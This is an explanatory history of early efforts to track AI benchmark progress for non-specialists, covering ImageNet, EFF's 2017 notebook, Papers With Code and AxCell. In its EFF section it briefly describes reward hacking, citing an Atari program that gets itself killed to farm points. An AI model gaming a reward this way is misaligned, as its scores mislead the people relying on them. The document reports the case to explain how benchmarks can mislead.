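# Early projects to track and summarize AI progress for non-specialists

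## Why people began tracking AI progress for outsiders

A tracker of AI progress is a public record of what artificial intelligence systems can do, updated as new results come out. It may be a web page, a database or a yearly report. Researchers, bloggers and nonprofit groups built the first trackers in the 2010s, when AI had begun to improve quickly and people outside the field had no easy way to see how quickly. Their intended readers came to include journalists, policymakers and ordinary users of technology. Only a few of these projects still add data in 2026.

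Deep learning, a method in which neural networks with many layers learn a task from examples, changed AI in the 2010s. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto used it to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and strong results in speech and games followed. Researchers still published these results one paper at a time. The AI Index, a yearly report that began at Stanford University in 2017, counted 18,664 AI papers in 2016, according to the trade site SupplyChainBrain. Even a specialist could struggle to find the best result on a given test. Rodrigo Benenson explains in *Who is the best at X?* that he began his list of computer vision results out of frustration with papers that left out the best-performing methods.

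Non-specialists learned about AI through announcements. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its software had matched people at transcribing phone calls. Researchers at IBM and the company Appen then found that people did better than Microsoft had thought, and Microsoft had to cut its error rate by a further 12 percent before repeating the claim in 2017. Someone who read one of these stories could not tell whether the improvement had taken one year or thirty, or how much remained to be done.

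Insiders were unsure too. In *Issue 21* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) wrote that development appeared to be speeding up, but that nobody knew how large the problem of AI was. He asked readers to email him with ideas for assessing progress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends digital civil liberties, started its own project in 2017 by asking what the ratio of hype to real progress was. Its staff could not find a good single place to look up the best results.

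### The ImageNet example

Comparing AI systems requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmark of the period was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. The organizers gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. They withheld the labels for a separate set of test photographs. Teams ran their programs on the test photographs and submitted the answers for scoring.

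The scoring rule, or metric, was top-5 error. A program names five categories for each photograph, and the judges count a mistake only if all five are wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, write this as

error = (1/N) × Σ_i min_j d_ij

where N is the number of test images and d_ij is 0 if guess j for image i is right and 1 if it is wrong. The five guesses are a concession to how photographs look. Each one has a single official label, but a picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, and a program should not lose marks for naming the mug. The organizers also tried a rule with one guess, and another in which confusing two breeds of dog cost less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three rules put the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only top-5.

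The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. The winning ImageNet entries give a fair picture of it for that benchmark. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, later known as AlexNet | 16.4% |
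| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Even a table this simple involves choices about which results to include. The Toronto team also entered a version of its 2012 system trained on extra photographs, which scored 15.3%. People cite both that score and the one in the table as "the" 2012 result.

Charts of ImageNet progress usually include a line at about 5% error for people. This is a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark, though here the group is one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, at about a minute each, with an error rate of 5.1%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, and about half of those mistakes came from not noticing that the right category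 was on the list. Over a third of the first annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, of which the benchmark has more than 120. The test therefore partly measures memory for categories, which is probably not what newspaper readers picture when they read that software "recognizes objects better than people". The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* warned in a footnote to its chart that the human line came from a single person and was not representative.

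The date when AI overtook people at labeling ImageNet images depends on which people it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people who took the test without training got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%, or an error of 19%. Software passed that median in 2012 and the trained annotator in 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues also counted an image as correct if either of their annotators had it right, which brought the human error down to 2.4% on a sample of 204 images. No winner got below that until 2017, though the samples differ, so this comparison is loose. SupplyChainBrain, citing the AI Index, gave 2014 as the year AI overtook people, but that year's winning program was still behind the trained annotator.

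The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017. The benchmark had reached saturation, meaning that top scores were so near the maximum that it no longer separated systems. Saturation can make a chart of scores misleading. Winning systems removed 42% of the remaining errors between 2010 and 2012 and 37% between 2015 and 2017, which is nearly the same pace. On a chart, however, progress would seem to have almost stopped, because the winning error fell by 11.8 percentage points in the first period and only 1.3 in the second.

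In *Performance Trends in AI*, Sarah Constantin (2017) first wrote that gains in image recognition were flattening as programs approached human accuracy. After others pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, she added a correction saying that, on a logarithmic scale, error rates had improved in roughly a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

Even with a better scale, a benchmark does not stay useful for long. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong official labels on about 5 of the 1,500 images they checked. If that rate held for the whole test set, faulty labels could account for about a seventh of the last winner's mistakes. Trackers then need a new test, and the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) had a section on harder tests beyond ImageNet.

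### The personal lists, 2013 to 2017

ImageNet covers only one task, so anyone who wanted a view of AI as a whole had to compile records from many tasks. The first people to do so worked alone or in pairs.

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, because she thought this bore on how fast a future AI might improve itself. MIRI (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, released the report that August. Her six domains were logic puzzles of a standard kind (Boolean satisfiability), game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, optimization problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. What she counted differed from one domain to the next:

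- Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by whom they beat.
- Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being a unit of handicap.
- The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year.
- Solvers for logic puzzles improved by 5 to 15% a year.

Across the domains, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. For machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks. Her vision charts came from an older contest than ImageNet. The 2012 ImageNet result, among the most important of the decade, was a year old and not yet part of a trend. It appears in her report as an anecdote, in an email from the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote that it had stunned the entire computer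 vision community.

Benenson's list was much narrower and, for its purpose, more thorough. It covered 20 datasets for recognizing, locating and outlining things in images. Each dataset had a leaderboard, a ranked table of systems and their scores. Contributors sent in results, and Benenson checked each entry once himself. He had collected 215 results on eleven datasets, including 50 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The four best MNIST entries on his *Classification datasets results* page have error rates of 0.21%, 0.23%, 0.23% and 0.24%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the best entry misread only two fewer digits than the next two.

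Gabriel Synnaeve's *wer_are_we* (2015) did the same for speech recognition. The title is a pun on word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Each row lists the error rate, the paper, its date and a short note. One system has an error rate of 4.9% on Switchboard, a set of phone calls between strangers, and 9.5% on CallHome, where the callers are mostly friends and relatives. This comparison is useful, but Synnaeve was writing for colleagues, so a newcomer would have to work it out from the column headings "SWB" and "CH", and the notes include phrases like "HMM-DNN E2E LF-MMI trained".

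In January 2017, Constantin published a post that assessed progress in chess, Go, Atari games, images, speech, translation and several language tests, with charts for most of them. She concluded that deep learning had brought a sudden jump in performance on images and speech, but had not beaten the earlier trend in strategy games and language. Her conclusion about language no longer holds, because deep learning went on to make its most visible gains there, but it was specific enough for readers to check against later data.

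Clark and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, gathered a joint collection of measurements. Brundage's own interest was forecasting. By January 2017 Brundage had a large set of scores on Atari video games, which he planned to publish. The scale for these games has a human baseline built in:

normalized score = (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

In the Atari tests, random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%. Brundage extended the trend on a graph and predicted, with 80% confidence, that the best median score over about 50 games would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434%. Brundage marked the forecast as true, but included a caveat from Marc Bellemare, an expert on the tests, that Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The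 best system on comparable resources had reached 223%, so the forecast would have been false if Brundage had specified equal computing power.

In 2017, Eckersley and Nasser merged data from these five efforts and several others into one EFF notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*.

### What an outsider needs

Benenson's list covers 20 datasets. Researchers already know which one matters for their work, but outsiders cannot tell which contests are still active and which ended years ago, so somebody has to select for them. Grace saw that selection introduces bias, because the problems people talk about may be the ones where progress has been unusually fast. She trusted contests that began before anyone knew the results more than success stories collected afterwards.

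Outsiders also need context that specialists already know. The ImageNet error of 3.57% means little without the 28.2% of five years earlier, and the 5% line for human error is misleading unless readers know that it represents one well-practised person. The Atari figure of 434% needs a note on computing power.

The hardest thing to supply is a plain statement of what nobody should infer from a score. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported that accuracy dropped significantly on newly collected test photographs, although they were meant to be of the same kind as the old ones. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation, measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Constantin could see no clear gain in BLEU from Google's new neural system of 2016, although human judges rated its translations 60 to 87% better. In speech recognition, by contrast,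 scores made systems look better than they were. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) doubted the very low error rates that others had reported on standard tests. Brundage had already scored his own forecast that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" in 2017 as false, because noise, accents and overlapping speakers still defeated the software. Grace expected such errors to lean towards overstating progress, because whatever is easy to measure tends to improve faster than what people care about, especially once developers aim at the measure.

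### The main trackers

Someone also has to keep a tracker up to date. A tracker counts as surviving if its owner still adds data in 2026, and as lapsed if its owner has stopped, even if people can still read the old pages. Papers With Code, a website that gathered machine learning leaderboards, has therefore lapsed, although volunteers have used its archive to build a new site with pages such as *Speech Recognition*. The table omits Grace's report and Constantin's post because each was a single publication. Epoch AI, in the last row, is a research group that records, among other things, the computing power developers use to train their models.

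| Tracker | Start | Host | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the best at X? | about 2013 | Benenson | Web tables of computer vision results | Lapsed |
| wer_are_we | 2015 | Synnaeve | List of speech recognition results | Lapsed |
| Measuring the Progress of AI Research | 2017 | EFF | Notebook of data and charts | Lapsed |
| AI Index | 2017 | Stanford University | Yearly report | Survived |
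| Papers With Code | 2018 | Independent at first, later Meta | Website of papers and leaderboards | Lapsed |
| Epoch AI's databases | 2022 | Epoch AI | Databases and charts | Survived |

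## Choosing what to count, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did in 2017

The personal lists covered whatever their compilers happened to follow. In 2017 EFF tried to list everything worth following in AI, including abilities that nobody yet knew how to test. Its staff had to decide what counted as a task or a measurement, and when to call a task solved. They recorded most of these decisions in the notebook, so readers can still check how each one affected the result.

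### The grant and the launch

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In May 2016 it discussed AI policy, computer security, international governance and the AI research field with Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, and his colleague Jeremy Gillula (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In November it recommended a $199,000 grant to EFF for preliminary work on "policy-relevant questions related to progress in artificial intelligence", according to its *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016). Open Philanthropy thought Eckersley's background in technology policy and advocacy made him a good candidate to lead the work. The stated purpose is broader than producing the notebook, so the notebook may have cost less than the full sum.

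Eckersley built the notebook with Yomna Nasser, also at EFF, and described it as a pilot project in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* on June 20, 2017. He wrote EFF's longer announcement with Gennie Gebhart, a colleague who also contributed to the notebook, according to InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*.

EFF wanted to know which types of AI it had to start dealing with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts". Badly designed machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and perpetuate inequality, and EFF argued that policymakers should be able to foresee such risks. In a Wired article that Strategic Study India (2017) reposted, Eckersley said he was looking for the policy implications of "the real version of AI, as opposed to the speculative version". He and Nasser did not try to forecast. They said they did not know when artificial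 general intelligence would arrive and that the project was not meant to find out.

### From a problem to a point on a chart

Eckersley and Nasser arranged their data in four levels. The examples in the table all belong to one entry.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An important category of task | Holding a sustained, probing conversation |
| Subproblem | A simpler case of the problem, or something a program must be able to do first | Understanding language and answering questions |
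| Metric | One way of measuring progress, usually a benchmark | Children's Book Test, named entities |
| Measurement | The score of one program at one time | 71.9% for the "GA reader", June 5, 2016 |

Eckersley and Nasser thought a good metric should specify both the skill a program has to learn and the kind of training data it learns from. The training data matters because a program may need far more examples than a person would. On bAbI, a set of simple reading questions from Facebook, a program called QRN scored 99.7% after training on 10,000 examples of each kind of question and 90.1% after training on 1,000. Eckersley and Nasser treated these as two separate metrics and counted only the one with 10,000 examples as solved.

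The measurement in the table comes from a June 2016 paper, *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*. It introduced the GA reader and gave its scores on several reading tests. In the Children's Book Test, a program reads a passage from a children's book and then fills a gap in the next sentence. In the named-entities version, the missing word is a name. To get this result into the notebook, a contributor would:

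1. Find the metric in the notebook, or define a new one and attach it to a problem.
2. Add a line of code with the date, the score, a short name for the program and a link to the paper.
3. Run the notebook again. The code adds a row to the metric's table and a point to its chart.
4. Send the change to EFF for approval.

The second step is harder than it looks, because researchers revise their papers after posting them. The GA reader paper was revised in December 2016 to include an improved program that scored 74.9%. Eckersley and Nasser entered both the original and revised results, each under its own date. Between those dates, two other programs had reached 72.0%. If a contributor had combined the revised score with the original date, the chart would have shown the GA reader about three points ahead of every other program for half a year, when it was actually slightly behind for almost all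 of that time.

Each problem could also carry tags, such as "vision" or "safety". Three of the tags compared the problem with human ability:

- "agi", short for artificial general intelligence, meant that most capable people can do it.
- "super" meant that only the very best people, or human organizations, can do it.
- "verysuper" meant that no person or organization can do it yet.

Eckersley and Nasser called human performance a "very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one, and some of their tagging decisions show how hard it is to apply. They gave the "agi" tag to learning ethical behavior from others, since most people learn ethics from their community. They did not give it to "avoiding reward hacking", which means not pursuing a reward in ways that defeat its purpose, because people can only partly do this. They gave addiction as an example of people failing at it.

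In practice, readers could learn little about a problem's difficulty from the three tags. In a version of the notebook with results up to August 2017, 27 of the 57 problems were tagged "agi" and two were tagged "super", and the list of totals did not include "verysuper". The "agi" tag covered both Pong, which programs had already mastered, and learning about catastrophic actions without ever taking one, which had no test.

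### What "solved" meant

The same version held 129 metrics, of which 61 (47%) were labeled "solved". Of the 129, 58 were Atari games, each with its own entry, and programs had solved 46 of them. Without Atari, 15 of 71 metrics (21%) were solved. Neither percentage is a good measure of how much of AI was finished, because both mainly reflect how finely Eckersley and Nasser divided each subject. They gave video games 58 metrics and translation three.

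The "solved" label also covered different kinds of success. For ImageNet or Pong it referred to a score, but three of the 15 solved metrics outside Atari had no scores and referred to published methods instead. One was federated learning, which trains a shared model while users' data stays on their devices. The other two were methods for making a program's error rates equal across groups of people, and because of these Eckersley and Nasser marked a whole problem about bias as solved.

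That label could mislead a policymaker, because equal error rates are only one standard of fairness. The notebook also listed another, under which the program must give a certain prediction to the same share of each group. The two standards usually conflict. Suppose that a program flags people who are likely to commit another crime. If p is the share of a group who will do so, m the share of those people whom the program misses, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake, then

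share flagged = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If m is 20% and f is 10% for everyone, the error rates are equal, but the program flags 45% of people in a group where p is 50% and 24% in a group where p is 20%. Flagging the same share of both groups would require different error rates, unless the program were no better than chance. Researchers can satisfy either standard, but someone else has to decide which one a court should use.

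Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who had a related doubt. He was unsure how useful measurement projects in general would be to officials, who he thought needed a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed measures of progress. His argument is persuasive on fairness, but weaker on whether speech recognition works well enough for the police to rely on it, because that depends on error rates and the recordings used to measure them.

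### Problems with no metric

Eckersley and Nasser's most unusual choice was to include problems that nobody could measure yet. Of the 57 problems, 34 had no metric. These included recognizing when an answer is uncertain, learning an important fact from a single example, and learning a new task without getting worse at an old one.

Many of the blanks concerned safety. Ten of the eleven problems tagged "safety" had no metric. The eleventh, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, matters for self-driving cars. It had five metrics, but Eckersley and Nasser had not yet imported any scores for them. The notebook therefore contained no measurements of safety, although safety was one of EFF's stated reasons for building it.

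The safety entries were still informative because they described ways a rising score can mislead. In the Atari game Road Runner, a program may get itself killed to stay on the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The notebook included a 2017 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which a human overseer prevented this. On a chart of Atari scores, points from the trick look the same as points from playing well. A reader who had seen the entry on reward hacking would know to ask how a program had earned its score.

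Listing problems that have no metric also helps with the selection bias that Grace had described, because a tracker limited to benchmarks leaves out whatever researchers cannot yet test. An official who read only the charts in 2017 would have learned a lot about image recognition but nothing about whether a program could detect when a task was beyond its abilities. These blanks can also show researchers where they need to build a test. Eckersley later worked on SafeLife, a benchmark that tests whether a program avoids needless damage while pursuing a goal, a problem the notebook had listed without a metric.

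Such an entry could not be charted because it had no dates or scores. Readers could not tell whether researchers were close to a solution or had barely started, and the entry would look the same a year later even if a lot had changed. Which blank entries to include was also a matter of judgment. Five of the safety problems linked to a single 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and a different group of experts might have drawn up a different list.

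In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) used the EFF's incomplete data to estimate which jobs AI was affecting most. They sorted the data into 16 categories and calculated a rate of progress for each, based on the logarithm of the error rate. They then linked the categories to 52 job skills, using their own estimates and the opinions of computer science PhD students, and weighted each skill by its importance and prevalence in each occupation.

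Felten and colleagues set progress to zero in categories where EFF had little or no data, so they counted missing measurements as a lack of progress. They did this for seven of the 16 categories, including conversation, writing computer programs, automated hacking and pedestrian detection. The highest rate was 0.271, for real-time video games, which had the most metrics. Conversation and programming were later among the areas where AI improved most.

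The resulting list of the most affected occupations began with airline pilots, physicists and surgeons. Telemarketers were second from the bottom, just above models, but would probably have ranked higher with a realistic figure for conversation. Felten and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not precise and tested it against the US government's plans to update its official job descriptions. The correlation was statistically significant but very small, at 0.07, so their scores explained about half of one percent of the variation. They nevertheless developed the approach further in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018).

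Eckersley and Nasser had not claimed that progress in these areas was zero. They called writing programs a "very unsolved problem" with one good dataset, and warned that the questions in the main test of conversation changed every year. But those warnings were in the text, and economists need numbers. A separate label for "not measured" in the published data might have prevented the mistake.

### Errors and contributors

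Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged that, for roughly their first 100 measurements, they had not carefully checked which version of a paper first contained the result. As the GA reader shows, a score may therefore appear on the chart months too early or too late. They asked contributors to link to a specific version of each paper from then on, so that a link without a version number would mark an entry that someone still had to check. The notebook held 1,636 measurements by late August 2017, so about 6% were doubtful.

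The tables contain other mistakes. A 12.6% error rate on one test for Deep Speech, a speech recognition system, appears twice, under December 7 and December 23, 2014. The duplicate probably came from merging two files of speech data, one of them based on Synnaeve's list. The Atari game Pitfall! also appears under two spellings, and a misspelling of "language" became a separate tag. These mistakes don't change any trends, but they make the totals slightly wrong and suggest that nobody had time to clean up after the merger. More seriously, the explanation of fairness standards used "demographic parity" to mean equal error rates, while researchers use the term for equal shares of predictions.

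EFF hoped that volunteers would help with such work, but contributing required technical skill. The notebook was a Jupyter notebook, which combines text, charts and the code that draws them. Contributors had to install Jupyter and Git, a program that records changes to files. They then copied the project to their own account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, downloaded the copy and ran two commands that stopped simultaneous edits from clashing. After that, they could add a result in the programming language Python and send it to EFF.

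Contributors could also use a Microsoft website, which was simpler but did not work well. The main archive of AI papers seemed to block requests from Microsoft's servers, so the notebook could not look up a paper's details automatically. The site also garbled some characters. Eckersley and Nasser later put a link beside each table that opened the right file in GitHub's online editor. This removed most of the installation work, but contributors still had to edit code.

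All of this suited machine learning researchers, whom EFF had asked for help. It suited journalists and policymakers much less, although EFF had said that they needed to understand the state of the field. Eckersley and Nasser had considered other ways to present the data and decided that a notebook was the most accessible for the time being. They hid much of the code and introduced many of the charts in plain language. A newcomer could learn, for example, that programs played most Atari games better than people, but only after scrolling past file names and tables of program abbreviations.

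The staff was also small. When readers asked why a dataset was missing, Eckersley and Nasser replied that there were "a tiny number of us" and invited them to add it. They did not track the speed or efficiency of training, though they said they would love to. The notebook's unsolved problems included building software that automatically finds new machine learning results in papers, which would have automated much of their work.

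### How the project ended

The notebook's title now includes "Archived", and a notice at the top says the project was active during 2017 and that nobody has updated it since. The newest results in that summer's version are from August 21, 2017, two months after the launch.

The code repository does not show exactly when the project ended. According to SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, a summary page on a site that follows open-source projects, the files were last changed about five years before 2026, or around 2021. That change may have been a code repair or a text edit rather than new data, so it does not contradict EFF's notice.

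Eckersley left EFF in 2018. On September 10, the Partnership on AI (2018), a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, announced him as its first director of research. It described measuring AI progress as one of his earlier research interests and said he remained a fellow at EFF. He discussed that work in October on the podcast Rationally Speaking, in the episode *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018).

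*Peter Eckersley*, EFF's memorial page for Eckersley, who died in 2022, gives a shorter account, in which he left EFF to found the AI Objectives Institute and study the malicious use of AI. In *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, he listed the Partnership among his previous jobs and called the institute new, so the Partnership came first. EFF's page does not mention the notebook.

EFF has not published a reason for ending the project. The most likely explanation, inferred from the dates and the stated plans, is that the pilot was finished and no other organizations took it over. The grant was for preliminary work, and Eckersley and Nasser had hoped that a coalition of organizations would eventually support the notebook as a community effort. By EFF's account, the updates had ended by the close of 2017, more than eight months before Eckersley's new job was announced. This rules out his departure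 as the cause, though it may explain why nobody restarted the project.

The data remained useful after the updates stopped. Eckersley and Nasser had published all of it in a format that other software could read, under a license that allowed reuse. The first AI Index drew on it in 2017, and Papers With Code later imported it.

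## Collecting results as they are published, as Papers With Code did

A list of benchmark results starts to go out of date as soon as someone publishes a better score. The time needed to keep it current is roughly

hours per month = benchmarks × new results per benchmark per month × minutes per entry / 60

EFF's notebook followed 129 metrics. If each one gained a result every month and each entry took 15 minutes, updating the notebook would take about 32 hours a month, or four working days. At the same rate, a tracker with 1,500 benchmarks would need 375 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs.

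An estimate of one result a month is too high for most benchmarks, but fifteen minutes per result is probably too low, because someone has to find a result before entering it. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 365 randomly chosen papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets. Only 14, or about one in 26, contained a new best score. At five minutes a paper, finding one record would take more than two hours.

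The number of machine learning papers had also grown by around 50% a year since 2015, to more than 33,000 in 2019, according to *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020). If results grew as fast as papers, collecting them would go from one person's full-time work to two people's within two years.

The owner of a tracker can do this work by hand, ask volunteers to help, or write software to do it. Benenson checked every entry himself, but he followed only 20 datasets.

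### NLP-progress

Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, started a list called NLP-progress in 2018. Kardas and colleagues cite his example of why the field needed one. In ten papers submitted to the same conference, researchers compared their programs with the best earlier program, but the scores they gave for it differed by more than 50 points in perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a program predicts the next word. Some of them had probably chosen a weak program for comparison, and nobody could tell from one paper alone.

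NLP-progress has pages for 39 topics in English and for 14 other languages. Anyone can propose a new row from a web browser, without the installation that EFF's notebook required. In instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-progress*, a page of statistics about the project, Ruder asks for results from published papers or influential preprints. At least one published paper besides the one that introduced the dataset must also have used it. Where another site already maintains a good leaderboard, NLP-progress saves work by linking to it.

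307 people have edited the files. Ruder made the most changes, 42, and the next most active person made 17. Volunteers' proposals still stayed open for two months on average while they waited for someone to approve them. In the last year that Ecosyste.ms recorded, nobody accepted any of the five changes people proposed, so the list is probably no longer maintained.

### How Papers With Code grew

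Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers With Code in 2018. DevClass, a news site for programmers, describes it as a hub for new machine learning papers that came with source code. They soon added leaderboards, and Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019) reported more than 500 in February 2019.

Each leaderboard combined a task, a dataset and a metric, such as image classification, ImageNet and top-5 accuracy. Changing any of the three made a different leaderboard, so one paper could belong on several. For instance, a paper on a program called EfficientNet reported that its best version had 84.4% top-1 accuracy and 97.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and also reported a result on photographs of cars. *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research* (Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer, 2021) found that papers in the site's data belonged on 4.1 leaderboards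 on average, and one belonged on 54.

The team filled many of the early tables with a program called sota-extractor, which copied results that others had already collected. It used a separate converter for each source, including EFF's notebook, NLP-progress and the official leaderboards of several benchmarks, to put the results into the same nested format. Each task contained datasets, each dataset contained a table, and each row of the table gave a program's name, its scores, and the paper's title, link and date. Anyone could then combine EFF's measurements with newer ones. But the format had no fields for EFF's "solved" labels or its tags comparing tasks with human ability, so it lost the context that Eckersley and Nasser had added for outsiders.

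Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in December 2019. MergerLinks (2019), a database of company deals, does not list the price. Stojnic and Taylor said the move would "further accelerate our growth". In April 2020, Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced a checklist from the Papers With Code team for researchers who publish code. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, added the checklist to its code submission process.

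The site did grow under its new owner.

| Date | Papers | Leaderboards or benchmarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | over 8,500 | over 500 | Synced |
| December 2019 | over 18,000 | 1,500 | Coursera |
| June 2022 | over 50,000 | over 5,000 | Blagec and colleagues |
| July 2025, final archive | 79,817 | 9,327 | CodeSOTA |

The December 2019 figures come from a blog post by Stojnic, which the online course provider Coursera cites in its history of Papers With Code. The 2022 figures come from *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). The last row comes from *How it works*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site meant to replace Papers With Code. These sources may count papers differently. The totals also overstate how much Papers With Code recorded about AI progress, because most of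 the papers probably had no benchmark scores attached. The results that Blagec and colleagues imported in August 2021 came from only 7,649 papers.

Several thousand volunteers contributed results, which was far more help than EFF or Ruder had, but Kardas and colleagues still found entering results by hand laborious and error-prone.

### Reading tables with AxCell

Stojnic, Taylor and Ruder all worked with Kardas on AxCell, a program for extracting results from papers automatically. It uses the LaTeX files in which most AI researchers write their papers, because these mark the rows and columns of every table. In a PDF, software has to guess them. AxCell works in five steps:

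1. It sorts a paper's tables into those that compare the new program with others, those that compare versions of the new program, and those without relevant results.
2. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own program, someone else's program or something else. To do so it looks up where the paper's text mentions the cell's contents. It hides the name itself, so that it has to learn from the surrounding words instead of memorizing well-known names.
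3. For each number, it gathers clues from the row and column, the caption, the abstract and the rest of the text.
4. It uses the clues to estimate which leaderboard the number belongs to.
5. It discards other people's programs and doubtful matches, then keeps the paper's best score for each leaderboard.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If k is a leaderboard and e_1, e_2 and so on are the clues, then

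P(k | clues) ∝ P(k) × P(e_1 | k) × P(e_2 | k) × …

Multiplying in this way simplifies the calculation by treating the clues as independent, although they are not. A clue that fits many datasets or metrics counts for less. For example, "acc" could mean any kind of accuracy, so it counts for less than "SST-2", which refers to a single dataset of film reviews.

Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell on papers that people had already labeled through Papers With Code. An extracted result counted as correct only if the task, dataset, metric and score were all right. By this standard, 37.4% of AxCell's results were correct, which is its precision. It found 23.2% of the results that people had recorded, which is its recall. The usual summary of the two is

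F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and AxCell's F1 was 28.7%.

On a smaller set of language papers, AxCell's F1 was 25.8%, compared with 7.5% for an earlier IBM system that worked from PDFs. When the systems had to identify only the task, dataset and metric, and not the score, the figures were 61.9% and 59.2%. AxCell was therefore much better at finding the right score, but only slightly better at recognizing what researchers had measured.

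The recall figure also leaves out many results. AxCell could match a number only to a leaderboard already on its list. The test papers contained 5,406 labeled results, but Kardas and colleagues scored AxCell only on the 2,802 that belonged to listed leaderboards. Its recall across all 5,406 was about 12%. Most of the gap would be results on benchmarks that were not on its list, and new benchmarks are especially important for tracking a fast-moving field.

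AxCell would have filled the site with mistakes if it had run without human review, so the team used it to assist contributors. A contributor picked a number in a paper's table, and AxCell suggested five leaderboards where it might belong. Kardas and colleagues tested these suggestions on tables whose cells people had already labeled correctly. When AxCell used a hand-made list of clue words, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of speech recognition results and 97% of results on outlining objects in images. Its first suggestion was right for about three quarters of the results. Choosing from a short list took volunteers less time than searching through thousands of leaderboards, but each entry still required a person.

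Kabongo and colleagues later reached an F1 of 93% on a different set of papers, but their program identified only the task, dataset and metric, not the score. They also left out leaderboards with fewer than five papers, where a program has few examples to learn from. Their program was trained on labels from Papers With Code, so it depended on years of volunteer work.

### How benchmarks age

Once thousands of results were in one place, researchers could study benchmarks as a group. Ott and colleagues, most of them at the Medical University of Vienna, analyzed 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all other language datasets combined, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as the rest in that field.

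To study how records changed, Ott and colleagues took the 654 benchmarks with enough data and sorted their curves by shape. Some benchmarks had several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves:

- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose early and then flattened.
- 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

Large gains in language clustered around 2018 and 2019, but Ott and colleagues found no general pattern that could be used to predict the next burst. This is a reason to be cautious about extending a benchmark's trend line into the future, as Brundage did with Atari.

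They measured the size of each step as

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

For the ImageNet winners, the 2012 step from 25.8% to 16.4% error makes up 36% of the total fall from 28.2% to 2.25%, and all the improvement after 2015 makes up 5%. The steps on any benchmark add up to 100%, whether the latest program is nearly perfect or barely better than the first, so the formula shows when progress came but not how much there was or how much remains.

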